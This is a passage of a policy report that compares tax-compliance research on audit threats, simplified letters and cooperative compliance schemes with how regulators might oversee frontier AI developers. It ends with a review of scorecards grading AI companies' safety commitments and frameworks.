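The Belgian experiments added deterrence messages only to the simplified letter, so the 1.2-point gain among late payers is the effect of adding a threat to a letter that was already clear. The same threat might have had a larger effect in the old letter, or readers might have missed it among the technical details.

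The simplified letters also contained threats. The simplified filing reminder warned in bold type of a fine and a tax increase. The deterrence message in the payment reminder began "These costs amount to 209.00 euro", which implies that the simplified letter had already mentioned the cost of paying late. Some of the gain from simplification may therefore have come from making the penalty easier to see.

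Penalties and enforcement did not depend on which letter a person received, so the experiments show the effect of describing enforcement more clearly rather than increasing it. The administration could also easily observe the main outcomes. It knew who had not filed and how much each late payer owed, so people could not hide anything by ignoring the letter.

### Threats of audits in Minnesota

Minnesota's experiment was about income the state could not easily see. In January 1995 the state's Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers to say that it would examine the returns they were about to file, and that it might also review earlier years if it found irregularities. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996), the department's own report, compared the change in these taxpayers' reported income and tax from the previous year with the change in a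 control group that received no letter.

Among people with incomes below $100,000, who made up 97% of taxpayers, the letter raised reported income by $1,131 and state tax by $87 on average, or about 6%. The sample deliberately over-represented people with low incomes and people with more opportunity to evade. After adjusting for this, Coleman estimated that tax rose by $41, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A more precise measure, the balance owed or refunded at filing, showed a clearer gain of $51.

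Most of the effect came from people who could hide income. Coleman classed taxpayers as high-risk if they had business or farm income and paid estimated tax, which people pay in instalments on income with no tax withheld. The letter raised their tax by $186, almost 10%, compared with $36 for everyone else in the lower and middle income groups. In a later analysis, *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod found no statistically significant effect among people without these kinds of income.

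The threat of an audit also had a small drawback. Among high-risk taxpayers with middle incomes, 8.2% of those who received the letter filed late, compared with 4.9% of the control group. The letter may have led people to spend longer on their returns, but the experiment didn't test this.

Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, found that people with incomes above $100,000 responded differently, with their reported income falling sharply compared with the control group. The economists suggest that these taxpayers treat an audit as a negotiation. If so, the return is an opening offer, and they have a reason to start low that an ordinary taxpayer who expects the auditor to find the true figure does not have.

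This result is less certain than the effect on other taxpayers. Only about 200 high-income people received the letter, and their incomes varied enormously from year to year. Coleman found no significant change in their average income or tax, though a statistical test much less sensitive to extreme values did show a modest decline. But 21% of those who received the letter reported extra income in a section of the state form for items such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13% of the control group. Coleman interpreted these results to mean that some high-income taxpayers became more compliant and others less so.

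The negotiation theory fits these results, but the experiment did not test it directly. If the theory is right, the threat of a close audit may have little effect on taxpayers with good advisers unless the authority can also establish the correct answer. Frontier developers are probably more like these taxpayers than like the average one, since they have expert staff and can dispute what counts as an adequate safeguard.

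### An offer of help in Minnesota

The Minnesota experiment also tested the effect of offering help to a comparable group. The department offered 3,448 taxpayers a special telephone line, open in the evenings and on Saturdays, where staff would answer questions about state and federal tax. Callers did not have to give their names. The department also sent a tax guide and a refrigerator magnet with the telephone numbers.

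The offer had no detectable effect on what people reported or paid. Among low- and middle-income taxpayers, average tax fell by about $1 relative to the control group. The margin of error includes an increase of up to about $46, roughly half the estimated effect of the audit letter before the adjustment for the sample.

Few people used the service. The line received 474 calls, so at most 14% of the group called it. The department's ordinary lines, which it had also improved that year, received calls equal to about 16% of all taxpayers. The experiment therefore tested a slight improvement on help that everyone could already get, and Coleman warned against concluding that taxpayer services in general have no effect.

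One result suggests that the help reduced mistakes. Among high-risk taxpayers with middle incomes, the department had to correct 4.2% of returns in the group offered help, compared with 7.5% in the control group. The audit letter did not produce a similar reduction. Help could plausibly prevent errors without increasing the income people declare, but this was one of many subgroup comparisons, so the difference may be due to chance.

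Another part of the experiment shows that a shorter form is not always easier to use correctly. Minnesota's standard form was one page long, and the department suspected it was too simple, because people had to look in the instruction booklet to see which deductions they could claim. It sent some taxpayers a two-page form that listed the common deductions. Among people who had claimed none the year before, 10% of those sent the longer form claimed one, compared with 7% of the control group. The longer form had no statistically significant effect on the tax they paid.

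### What Danish taxpayers learned from audits

The Danish experiment separated the effect of experiencing an audit from that of expecting one. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

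According to an earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the audits found that people evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties reported to the authority, and on 37% of the income that only they reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so these figures imply that Danes hid about 2% of their income, and that nearly nine-tenths of the hidden income was in the self-reported category. The true rate of evasion on self-reported income may be higher, because even a thorough audit can miss cash payments.

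Both audits and threats raised self-reported income the following year. The audit result is stronger evidence than the earlier research that Kirchler and colleagues reviewed, in which past audits had only a weak effect on later compliance. Kleven and colleagues interpret the effect of past audits as learning, since people who have been audited revise their view of how likely the authority is to catch them. Letters that gave a higher probability of an audit had a larger effect, as the deterrence model predicts.

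NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), a summary from an American economic research organisation, attributes low evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. The evidence is strong but not experimental, because the researchers did not randomly choose whose income third parties would report. People who run their own businesses may differ from employees in other ways, although only a very large difference in honesty would explain a gap between 0.3% and 37%. As with American sole proprietors, third-party reporting also does not explain why Danes declared most of their self-reported income.

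People can also learn from an audit that the authority misses a lot. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm studied this in a laboratory by varying how much undeclared income audits detected. Effective audits raised compliance afterwards, while ineffective ones lowered it. The people who had been relatively compliant responded most strongly. The stakes in a laboratory are much smaller than on a real tax return, but superficial audits of AI developers could have a similar effect. If an inspector misses a skipped safety test, the company could become more confident that nobody will notice the next one.

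### Evidence from other tax letters

Researchers have tested tax letters in about 40 countries, so the evidence doesn't depend on Belgium, Denmark and Minnesota, which might be unusual. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2025) is a meta-analysis of these trials. Simple reminders raised the share of people who complied by 2.7 percentage points. Adding an appeal to people's moral reasons for paying raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a deterrence message instead raised it by another 3.2 points. Only about a quarter of taxpayers in the control groups, which received no letter, complied, so a reminder with a deterrence message raised the average to only about 31%.

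The starting point is low because more than half of the estimates come from people who had already missed a deadline. Letters had an effect 2.7 points larger on them than on taxpayers in general. The effects were also larger in the first two months than later, which fits the Belgian pattern. Antinyan and Asatryan caution that these comparisons between studies are only suggestive.

Even within the same studies, threats worked better than moral appeals, by 2.4 points. This supports the Belgian result that moral messages are weak, although the average moral message worked slightly better than the Belgian ones. In Minnesota, a letter explaining what taxes pay for had no effect, but one stating that most people pay what they owe may have had a small effect. Moral appeals in letters are a weak test of whether conscience matters, though, because a few sentences may not change what people believe.

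The meta-analysis cannot show whether simpler letters generally work better than threats, because it has no separate category for simplification and groups the Belgian redesign with a mix of other messages. The effect of plain reminders does support one of the facilitation model's claims, that some people fail to comply because they forget or aren't paying attention.

The average effects are probably overestimates. Antinyan and Asatryan found that imprecise estimates leaned towards positive effects, whereas chance alone should have produced errors in both directions. More than 60% of results close to the threshold for statistical significance also fell on the significant side. Both patterns suggest that researchers or journals favour successful trials. Antinyan and Asatryan doubt that this bias explains why deterrence messages did better than reminders alone, but the figures of 2.7 and 3.2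 points are best read as upper estimates.

Antinyan and Asatryan cite an earlier meta-analysis of laboratory tax games, which found that a higher audit probability made people more likely to comply at all, but that those who did comply declared less. A regulator that counts how many companies file a safety report could therefore see an improvement while the reports become less complete.

### Which failures each approach can reach

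The evidence for clearer letters and reminders is strongest where the duty is known, the failure is visible and compliance takes one simple step. For a frontier developer, the closest equivalents are a late system card or an overdue risk summary. Judging by the results for late payers in Belgium, a better notice could help a lot in such cases if the existing one is confusing, but much less if it is already clear. This comparison may still overstate the benefit of simpler notices, because a company with a legal department is less likely than a private taxpayer to lose track of a deadline.

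The evidence for audits and threats of audits is strongest where a failure is hidden. In Minnesota and Denmark, they led people to report more of the income that nobody else could easily check. A clearer reporting template would not reveal that a company had skipped an internal test, but routine information from outsiders might. An AI regulator could get that information from an outside testing company that reports its results directly to the regulator.

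These experiments changed what people knew, how much trouble compliance involved or how likely they thought they were to get caught, but none changed the amount of tax they owed. They therefore provide no direct evidence about the substantive burden of a safety commitment, such as a delayed release.

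## Tax records on easier filing, audits and large companies

The experiments in Belgium, Minnesota and Denmark studied individual taxpayers. Large companies are more like frontier developers because they have expert staff, complicated affairs and regular contact with the authorities. But most of the evidence on large companies comes from tax records, surveys and changes in policy, so it is weaker than evidence from randomised experiments. It suggests that close cooperation with the tax authority makes companies more certain of what they owe, but does not clearly make them pay more. More frequent audits seem to make them pay slightly more.

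### Pre-filled returns and electronic filing

A pre-filled tax return contains figures the tax authority already has, such as wages reported by employers. The taxpayer checks them and adds anything missing. Denmark began pre-filling charitable donations in 2008, when charities started reporting gifts directly to the tax authority. Gillitzer and Skov (2018), in *The use of third-party information reporting for tax deductions*, found that the number of people claiming the deduction roughly doubled. Many Danes had apparently been missing out on the deduction because they forgot to claim it or thought it wasn't worth the trouble. This supports the facilitation model's claim that having to make even a little effort can change what people do, though here the easier return reduced government revenue.

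Pre-filling can also introduce mistakes. *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2017) reports an online experiment in which British taxpayers complied less when the form already contained a figure that was too low. People may find it easier to leave a wrong number alone than to enter one themselves.

Filing tax returns online saved firms in Tajikistan about five hours a month but did not change how much tax they paid on average. Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, ran a randomised trial comparing online filing with handing returns to an official. Firms that had seemed likely to evade tax paid about twice as much as before, while the others paid less. The economists' explanation is that online filing removed the meeting at which some firms colluded with officials and others gave in to officials' demands.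 If so, the time saved had little to do with the change in payments.

### When the authority itself adds to the cost

A tax authority can make compliance harder by answering questions late or unhelpfully. *Compliance costs caused by agency action* (Eichfelder and Kegels, 2012) estimated the effect from four surveys of Belgian businesses between 2000 and 2006. The businesses reported how much time and money they spent on tax paperwork and rated the tax administration on seven points, including the speed and precision of its answers. According to the estimate, an unhelpful administration raised these costs by about 25%.

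However, a business with a heavy burden may give the authority bad ratings out of annoyance. Eichfelder and Kegels reasoned that annoyance would lower all seven ratings alike. Instead, costs were clearly higher among businesses that complained of late, imprecise or irrelevant answers, but not among those that complained of trouble finding the right office. They therefore measured whether each business rated the authority worse on the points that mattered for costs than on the rest. This approach is ingenious but partly circular, because they used the same surveys to decide which points mattered and to estimate how much. Response rates were also low, between 7.5% and 23.3%.

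The surveys did not record whether businesses paid the right amount of tax, so Eichfelder and Kegels could only infer how higher costs affect compliance. They thought higher costs could either increase or reduce it. An authority that can demand more documents from an uncooperative business has an informal way to punish it, which may encourage cooperation. But a heavier burden may make businesses less willing to comply, unless they believe the extra information makes evasion easier to detect.

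This burden is heaviest for small businesses relative to their size. Self-employed people spent an average of 12.5% of their turnover on tax paperwork, compared with 0.07% for enterprises with a turnover above €50 million. Cutting a large enterprise's paperwork costs by a quarter would save it less than 0.02% of its turnover. If the cost of AI safety reporting follows a similar pattern, a more helpful regulator would make much more difference to a start-up than to the large developers the state laws cover.

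### How taxpayers report after an audit

An audit can raise or lower the income a taxpayer reports for years afterwards, depending on its result. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?*, studied ordinary IRS audits of self-employed Americans. On average, audited taxpayers later reported 15% more taxable income. Those told to pay more tax reported 64% more in the year after the audit and 44% more three years after it. Those whose audit found no additional tax due reported 15% less in the following year and 21% less after three years.

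Several things could explain the fall after a clean audit. The auditor may have missed some income, and the taxpayer then learned that the IRS could not find it. This would fit Kasper and Alm's laboratory result that ineffective audits lower compliance. Some taxpayers may have been paying more than the law required, to be safe, and stopped after the audit. Honest taxpayers may also have resented the suspicion. The tax records do not show which of these happened.

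The size of these effects is also uncertain because the IRS did not choose the audited taxpayers at random. Authorities often audit a return because the income on it looks unusually low. If the taxpayer had a bad year, their income would probably recover afterwards even without an audit. Comparing audited taxpayers with similar unaudited ones reduces this problem but cannot rule it out.

Corporations also seem to consider when the next audit is likely. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, used IRS records to follow companies after an audit. The companies gradually became more aggressive in reducing their tax for a few years, then sharply less so. The economists think companies calculate that another audit is unlikely soon after the last one, and become more careful as the next one approaches. A yearly audit, such as the one Illinois will require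 of AI developers from 2028, would leave less room for this cycle.

A clean audit could also lead an AI developer to decide that it can safely test less, if it had been testing more than its framework required.

### How cooperative compliance works

In a cooperative compliance programme, a large company discloses its difficult tax questions as they arise, and the tax authority tells the company how it will treat them. In an ordinary audit, the authority may challenge a return years after the company files it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that has promoted these programmes, calls the arrangement "transparency in exchange for certainty".

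The American version is the Compliance Assurance Process, or CAP, which the IRS launched as a pilot in 2005 and made permanent in 2011. Companies must reapply every year. For the 2027 programme, the IRS (2026) requires applicants to have at least $10 million in assets and not be in an investigation or lawsuit that would limit its access to their current tax records. They must also be publicly traded or, if privately held, provide audited financial statements. Companies use the forms listed on the IRS's *Compliance assurance process* page to name their likely tax issues and describe their transactions with subsidiaries, cross-border activities and internal tax controls.

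If the IRS accepts the application, the company signs a memorandum that sets out what each side must do. The text is the same for every company apart from the name, tax number and year, according to the IRS's *Compliance assurance process (CAP)* questions and answers. During the year, the company discloses its important transactions, and the two sides try to agree on how to tax them before the company files its return. The IRS then has much less to examine after filing. Companies with few issues can move into two phases, Compliance Maintenance and Bridge Plus, in which the IRS reviews less.

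Austria tested a similar scheme, called horizontal monitoring, from 2011 and wrote it into law in 2019. *The Effects of Cooperative Compliance on Firms’ Tax Risk, Tax Risk Management* (Eberhartinger and Zieser, 2021) describes how companies joined the pilot, which was open to those with a turnover above €40 million. An applicant had to show that it had complied in the past, and it had to have, or be willing to build, a tax control framework (a set of internal procedures for finding and correcting tax errors). The authority then carried out a final ordinary audit, and both sides signed a declaration of intent. After that, managers and tax officers usually met every three or six months to settle current questions.

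The Austrian agreements were not legally binding. Either side could have gone to court, and the authority could have audited the company later, but an official evaluation suggests that both sides generally kept to the agreements. Companies that wanted a binding answer could request a formal ruling.

The Dutch scheme is more flexible. By default, the Netherlands Tax Administration treats every large business as a possible member, then adjusts its approach to the company's apparent willingness to comply. According to *The cooperative approach to corporate tax compliance* (Siglé, Goslinga and colleagues, 2022), a company can sign a covenant with the administration in which both sides commit to trust, mutual understanding and transparency. It can also work cooperatively without signing one. An official called a client coordinator handles the administration's dealings with each company.

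### What companies gain from cooperation

Members of the Austrian pilot reported much greater certainty about their taxes. Eberhartinger and Zieser surveyed tax managers at 9 of the 13 member groups and at 31 comparable large firms that remained under ordinary audits. The managers rated changes on a scale from −3 (strong decrease) to +3 (strong increase).

| Average reported change | Members (9) | Other firms (31) |
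|---|---|---|
| Certainty about tax treatment | +2.2 | −0.4 |
| Tax risk | −0.8 | +1.2 |
| Compliance costs | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Quality of tax risk management | +1.2 | +1.1 |

Tax risk here means the chance and size of an unpleasant tax surprise. The difference in certainty is large enough that it is probably real, even with only nine members. The scheme was also meant to provide certainty.

The evidence on cost is much weaker. Eberhartinger and Zieser conclude that members' compliance costs decreased, but members reported a slight average increase, though a smaller one than other firms did. Part of that difference may arise because members described changes since they had joined, usually four to seven years earlier, while most of the other firms described the past ten years. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference was no longer statistically significant. They did find a significant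 link from membership through greater certainty to lower costs, but a single survey cannot establish which came first.

The managers who answered on the members' behalf also ran their companies' participation in the scheme, so they had a motive to see joining as a good decision. Members and other firms reported similar improvements in their tax compliance. The members' effective tax rates, the share of profit they pay in tax, showed no trend while they took part.

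American companies that joined CAP reduced their reserves for tax claims that the authorities might reject by about 16.5% relative to companies that did not join, according to *Tax Uncertainty and Voluntary Real-Time Tax Audits* (Beck and Lisowsky, 2014). The study used the reserves that companies must report in their accounts and adjusted for differences between the two groups.

A smaller reserve could mean that a company stopped making doubtful claims, or that the IRS had accepted the same claims earlier. Only the first would mean that compliance had improved. Beck and Lisowsky's results suggest that the reserves reflect both aggressive tax planning and plain uncertainty, so the 16.5% fall probably reflects changes in both.

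CAP companies also have shorter disputes. Paparcuri (2020), in a doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, found that companies that disclosed taking part in CAP listed fewer past tax years as still open to examination. But the programme's rules may account for some of this. A returning applicant can generally have no more than one filed return still open, according to the IRS's *Highlights and updates for the CAP 2027 application period*, so companies with long disputes may not qualify.

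Early cooperation may take up a lot of the authority's staff time. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reviewed the programme eight years after it began. Its report, *The Compliance Assurance Process Has Received Favorable Feedback* (2013), called for further analysis of the costs and benefits. Accounting Today's *TIGTA CAP program works but needs assessment* reported that the IRS still had no plan for a thorough evaluation of the programme's data. CAP audits were also using substantially more staff hours, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. An authority that hopes cooperation will free staff to work on other companies may therefore have less staff time for them.

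### Cooperative companies are the ones that join

The main problem with these comparisons is that companies choose whether to apply and authorities choose whom to accept. In Austria, members had better systems for managing tax risk than other firms (5.5 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), but both groups reported about the same improvement over time. The members were probably already ahead when they joined, which would mean the scheme did not cause the difference.

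The Austrian authority also excluded banks and the largest manufacturing groups from its pilot because their structures and business models were too complex. In the United States, companies with medium-sized reserves were more likely to join CAP than those with small or large ones. Companies with small reserves may have had little uncertainty to remove, while those with large reserves may have had more to lose by disclosing their plans.

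The best evidence on tax compliance comes from the Netherlands, where researchers compared companies' attitudes with the results of audits. Siglé and colleagues surveyed managers at 169 large firms, 47 of which had signed covenants. Experienced teams from the tax administration audited all 169 firms between 2014 and 2016. The administration had selected the firms for research rather than on suspicion, so the audits give a fairer picture of compliance than ordinary ones would. Three of the four researchers worked for the tax administration, though they wrote in a personal capacity.

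Auditors corrected the corporate income tax returns of 59% of the firms and the value added tax returns of 57%. Firms with a covenant did not have significantly fewer or smaller corrections than firms without one. Siglé and colleagues point out that a covenant might work by improving the firm's relationship with the tax authority, which their analysis counted separately. But having a covenant had no significant correlation with corrections even before they separated the two effects. Only 47 firms had a covenant, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one seems unlikely.

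The same study offers some evidence that a good working relationship with the tax authority matters. Firms that rated the relationship highly had fewer and smaller corrections to their corporate income tax, but not to their value added tax. The researchers suggest this difference arises because senior managers deal with both the authority and the difficult corporate tax questions, while value added tax is mostly handled through routine and software.

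This result is fragile, however. The quality of the relationship had almost no correlation with the corrections until the researchers held other factors constant, including how fairly the firm thought the authority treated it. In the same analysis, firms that felt fairly treated had more and larger corrections, which the researchers could not explain. Managers who rated fairness highly usually rated the relationship highly too, so the analysis may not have separated the two reliably.

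Companies with better internal tax controls had fewer corrections, but the total amount corrected was not smaller. Siglé and colleagues suggest that controls catch accidental mistakes, while deliberate decisions to take an aggressive tax position are usually made outside the normal routine. They also mention that good controls may help a company hide such decisions from auditors. Similar controls at an AI developer could stop staff from forgetting a promised test, but they would do less to stop executives from deciding to release a model without it.

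### Does a higher chance of an audit reduce tax avoidance?

American companies appear to pay more tax when the IRS audits more. Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman (2012), in *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?*, compared public companies across years and size groups with different audit rates. They estimated that raising the audit probability from 19% to 37% increased a company's effective tax rate by nearly 2 percentage points, which amounts to about 7% more tax.

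A 7% increase is a lot of money when the taxpayers are large corporations, but it is a modest response to almost twice as many audits. The estimate also depends on comparing companies of different sizes in different years, which differ in more than their audit rates. The researchers adjusted for this in several ways and got similar results. Still, the study measures tax avoidance, much of which is legal, so it doesn't show that the companies broke fewer rules. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to avoiding less tax would be interpreting its own framework less in its own favor, for example by testing a model even though it falls just short of the threshold.

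Familiarity with the tax authority may weaken the effect of audits. Siglé and colleagues discuss research by Kubick and colleagues (2017), who found that companies located near the relevant tax office were more aggressive in reducing their tax. The suggested reason is that these companies know more about how the authority chooses and conducts its audits. This evidence is indirect, since companies near a tax office may differ in other ways. But any company that works closely with the people who check it may also learn their methods, which could make the checks less effective. This includes the AI companies that now have assessors working inside them.

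Some Spanish companies kept their reported revenue down to avoid closer monitoring. A special unit of the tax authority watches companies that report more than €6 million in revenue. In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found an unusual number of companies reporting just less than that. The pattern was strongest in industries whose transactions leave a longer paper trail, which suggests that companies fear monitoring most when the authority has records to check.

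AI laws have similar thresholds. The leading developers are far too large to stay under California's $500 million revenue limit, but a smaller company could plan a training run to stay just below 10^26 operations. It could do so honestly, by training a smaller model, or it could count the operations in a favourable way.

### Few companies and little outside information

Cooperative compliance depends on the threat of an ordinary audit. Austria's tax authority audits large businesses for almost every tax year, but the audit may come long after the company has filed its return. Such a company values an early answer because it replaces a late and possibly expensive one. An AI developer in California faces no routine audit, so a regulator's offer to settle questions early would remove little risk. More auditing could therefore make cooperation more attractive, which is a reason to treat auditing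 and cooperation as complements.

An AI regulator would also find it harder to offer certainty. A tax authority can tell a company how it will tax a transaction, and usually has law and past cases to guide it. A regulator that declared a developer's safeguards adequate would be making a prediction about a new technology. If somebody defeated the safeguards a month later, the regulator would have to withdraw its assurance or defend a bad decision. It could more easily give early answers on narrower questions, such as whether a change to a model is large enough to require new tests.

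Frequent audits would be more practical for frontier developers because there are so few of them. A regulator could audit every developer each year, so none could hope to avoid an audit. But audits can miss breaches, and if auditors noticed only one breach in ten, the chance of detection would still be 10%. Studies of corporate audit rates provide little evidence about this problem, because they estimate the effect of changing a company's chance of being audited.

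Tax auditors can also compare a company's figures with outside records. Its sales appear in its customers' books, its loans in its bank's records and its profits in accounts that an independent auditor has already examined. These records are less complete than the reporting that kept Danish employees honest, but a dangerous-capability test often leaves no outside record. The same number of audits would therefore probably achieve less at AI companies than the 7% estimate suggests, unless developers had to keep detailed records.

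AI regulators have one advantage over tax authorities, because outsiders can test a released model and sometimes discover that its safeguards are weaker than the developer said. No outsider can check a company's tax return this way. But tests of released models come too late to prevent the release, and they cannot reveal risks from models that a company uses only internally.

The selection problem would be worse with so few companies. If three developers joined a cooperative scheme and then kept nearly all their commitments, there would be too few similar companies outside the scheme to tell whether they would have done so anyway. The Austrian authority could also leave its most complex companies under ordinary audits while it learned how to run the programme. An AI regulator that did the same would probably leave out the developers whose models pose the greatest risks.

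## Scorecards of how far AI companies keep their commitments

Researchers and advocacy groups judge whether AI companies keep their safety commitments mainly from what the companies publish. Nobody has records equivalent to tax audits, which let researchers compare what people paid with what they owed. The most detailed scorecard of the White House commitments gives an average score of 53% for 2024. More recent scorecards mostly grade the companies' safety frameworks, which reveal little about whether the companies follow them. Companies generally scored better on commitments that look cheap than on expensive ones, but with important exceptions, and cost is only one possible explanation.

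### The White House commitments at the end of 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, 15 of which signed in 2023 and the last, Apple, in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to research societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

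The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the scoring period ended.

A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own publications, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Otherwise it scored zero. News reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. A zero can therefore mean that the company broke its promise, that it kept the promise without publishing evidence, or that the researchers did not find the right document. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score zero on them.

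Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned the point for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) by outsiders but not the one for red-teaming by their own staff. It seems unlikely that all three invited outsiders to attack their models without ever trying it themselves, so they probably missed the second point because they had not published enough about their own tests.

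Other scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies also earned points for things they might have done without a promise. The 53% could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of adherence. The public reporting score, 64%, is easier to interpret because a company that publishes nothing has broken that commitment.

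### Do cheaper commitments score higher?

If cost is the main obstacle, companies should meet cheap commitments more often than expensive ones. Wang and colleagues did not measure cost, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements of what each commitment demands from a developer of large models. The last column averages Wang and colleagues' scores for the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

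| Commitment | Likely cost | All 16 companies | Six Forum members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | Medium | 92% | 100% |
| Public reporting | Low | 64% | 81% |
| Research on societal risks | Up to the company | 55% | 75% |
| Sharing information on risks | Low | 53% | 83% |
| Red-teaming | High | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | Up to the company | 35% | 50% |
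| Rewards for reporting flaws | Low | 34% | 75% |
| Security of model weights | High | 17% or 23% | 44% |

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights because its text and table score Palantir differently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, which produces the 17% average in the abstract. The table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

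The scores appear to support the cost hypothesis, but they come from few observations. All 16 companies together average 50% on the three low-cost commitments and less than 30% on the two high-cost ones. The six Forum members average 80% and 56%. If those six had earned two or three more points for red-teaming, they would have done as well on it as on public reporting.

Marking AI-generated media doesn't fit the pattern, because it takes substantial engineering and still has the highest score. The score is high partly because companies without audio or image models automatically got full marks, but the eight companies with such models still averaged 84%. Six of those eight help to run the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains a shared standard for recording where media came from. The standard may have made the commitment easier to keep, which would support the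 facilitation model. Alternatively, these companies may have been happy to promise something they were already building.

Rewards for reporting flaws are an exception in the other direction. Paying outsiders who find a weakness costs a large company little, yet half of the signatories scored zero. Companies are unlikely to be keeping such programmes secret, since a reward works only if people know about it. At least one zero may have been due to unclear wording. Salesforce had a reward programme but earned no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. If it did, a standard template could have fixed this at almost no cost.

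Comparing steps within the same commitment gives somewhat better evidence, because the companies and the subject stay the same:

- All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing safety information, and nine shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government.
- All 16 described what their models could do, and 15 said which uses were inappropriate. Only five published safety evaluations.
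- Eight companies documented red-teaming by outsiders, and seven documented their own. Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk that the commitment named.

For all three commitments, companies were least likely to take the most demanding step. This fits the cost hypothesis, but the steps also differ in how much they benefit the company. Describing a model's abilities helps to sell it, so companies would probably do that even if it were expensive. Publishing a worrying test result could put customers off.

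### Other reasons for low scores

Secrecy could explain much of the low score for protecting model weights. Describing defences in detail may help a thief, and the commitment did not require companies to publish them. However, each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company besides Palantir, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security. The scores cannot show how many companies had good defences but did not disclose them.

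Many of the commitments were also vague. The White House document did not define what a company must do to "protect children" or how much red-teaming was enough. Wang and colleagues say this ambiguity was a main source of their initial disagreements. It could have lowered scores by leaving companies unsure what to do, or raised them because the researchers accepted minimal steps.

Some commitments did not apply to every company, and the scoring treated these cases inconsistently. A few signatories mostly do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect, and they generally scored zero on weight security. Companies without audio or image models, however, got full marks for marking media. This inconsistency explains part of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap is smaller but still wide among the Forum members, who all develop large models.

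Company size could matter because a large company can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. The six Forum members averaged 74% overall, and the other ten companies averaged about 41%. But Apple, Nvidia (50%) and IBM (53%) are also large, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. The Forum also publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet their commitments. As with cooperative tax programmes, though, the members chose to join and may already have been more committed to safety. Similarly, the first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues think this is because the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better.

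### Grading the safety frameworks

Scorecards published since then have focused on safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers work at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation that helped the Emirati company G42 write one of the 12. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on how fully it addressed 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

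The median score was 18%. Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) did best, and Cohere (8%) did worst. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

These scores are based on what a company's document says rather than on its conduct. A company therefore scores well if it makes detailed promises and ignores them, and badly if it takes great care but writes little down. The criteria also do not test whether thresholds are set at a sensible level. For judging adherence, the scores are most useful for showing how much an outsider could check. Stelling and colleagues marked down phrases such as "may consider" and concluded that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether the company kept them.

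The results also suggest that paperwork is not the only obstacle to stronger promises. The gap between the median and the best existing provisions was largest in risk governance, at 20% against 75%. This area includes internal audits and naming an executive responsible for risk, which other industries have done for decades. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a risk executive was also zero. Writing these measures into a framework would take little effort, but they could give someone the standing to challenge a release, which may concern company leaders much more than the paperwork.

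*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions of companies' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision did not identify what had changed and in which direction. This share was higher for weakenings (70%) than for strengthenings (52%).

The figures depend on some debatable choices. A commitment that became stricter in one respect and looser in another counted as weakened. An AI model did the first round of coding, and Zhu individually reviewed about a third of it, with no second human coder. But even if the true share of weakenings were somewhat lower, it would be a serious problem for anyone relying on these promises. The cost hypothesis would predict that the weakened commitments were about to become expensive. Zhu's figures cover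 only the text of the commitments, so they do not show how many were.

### Who published a framework after Seoul

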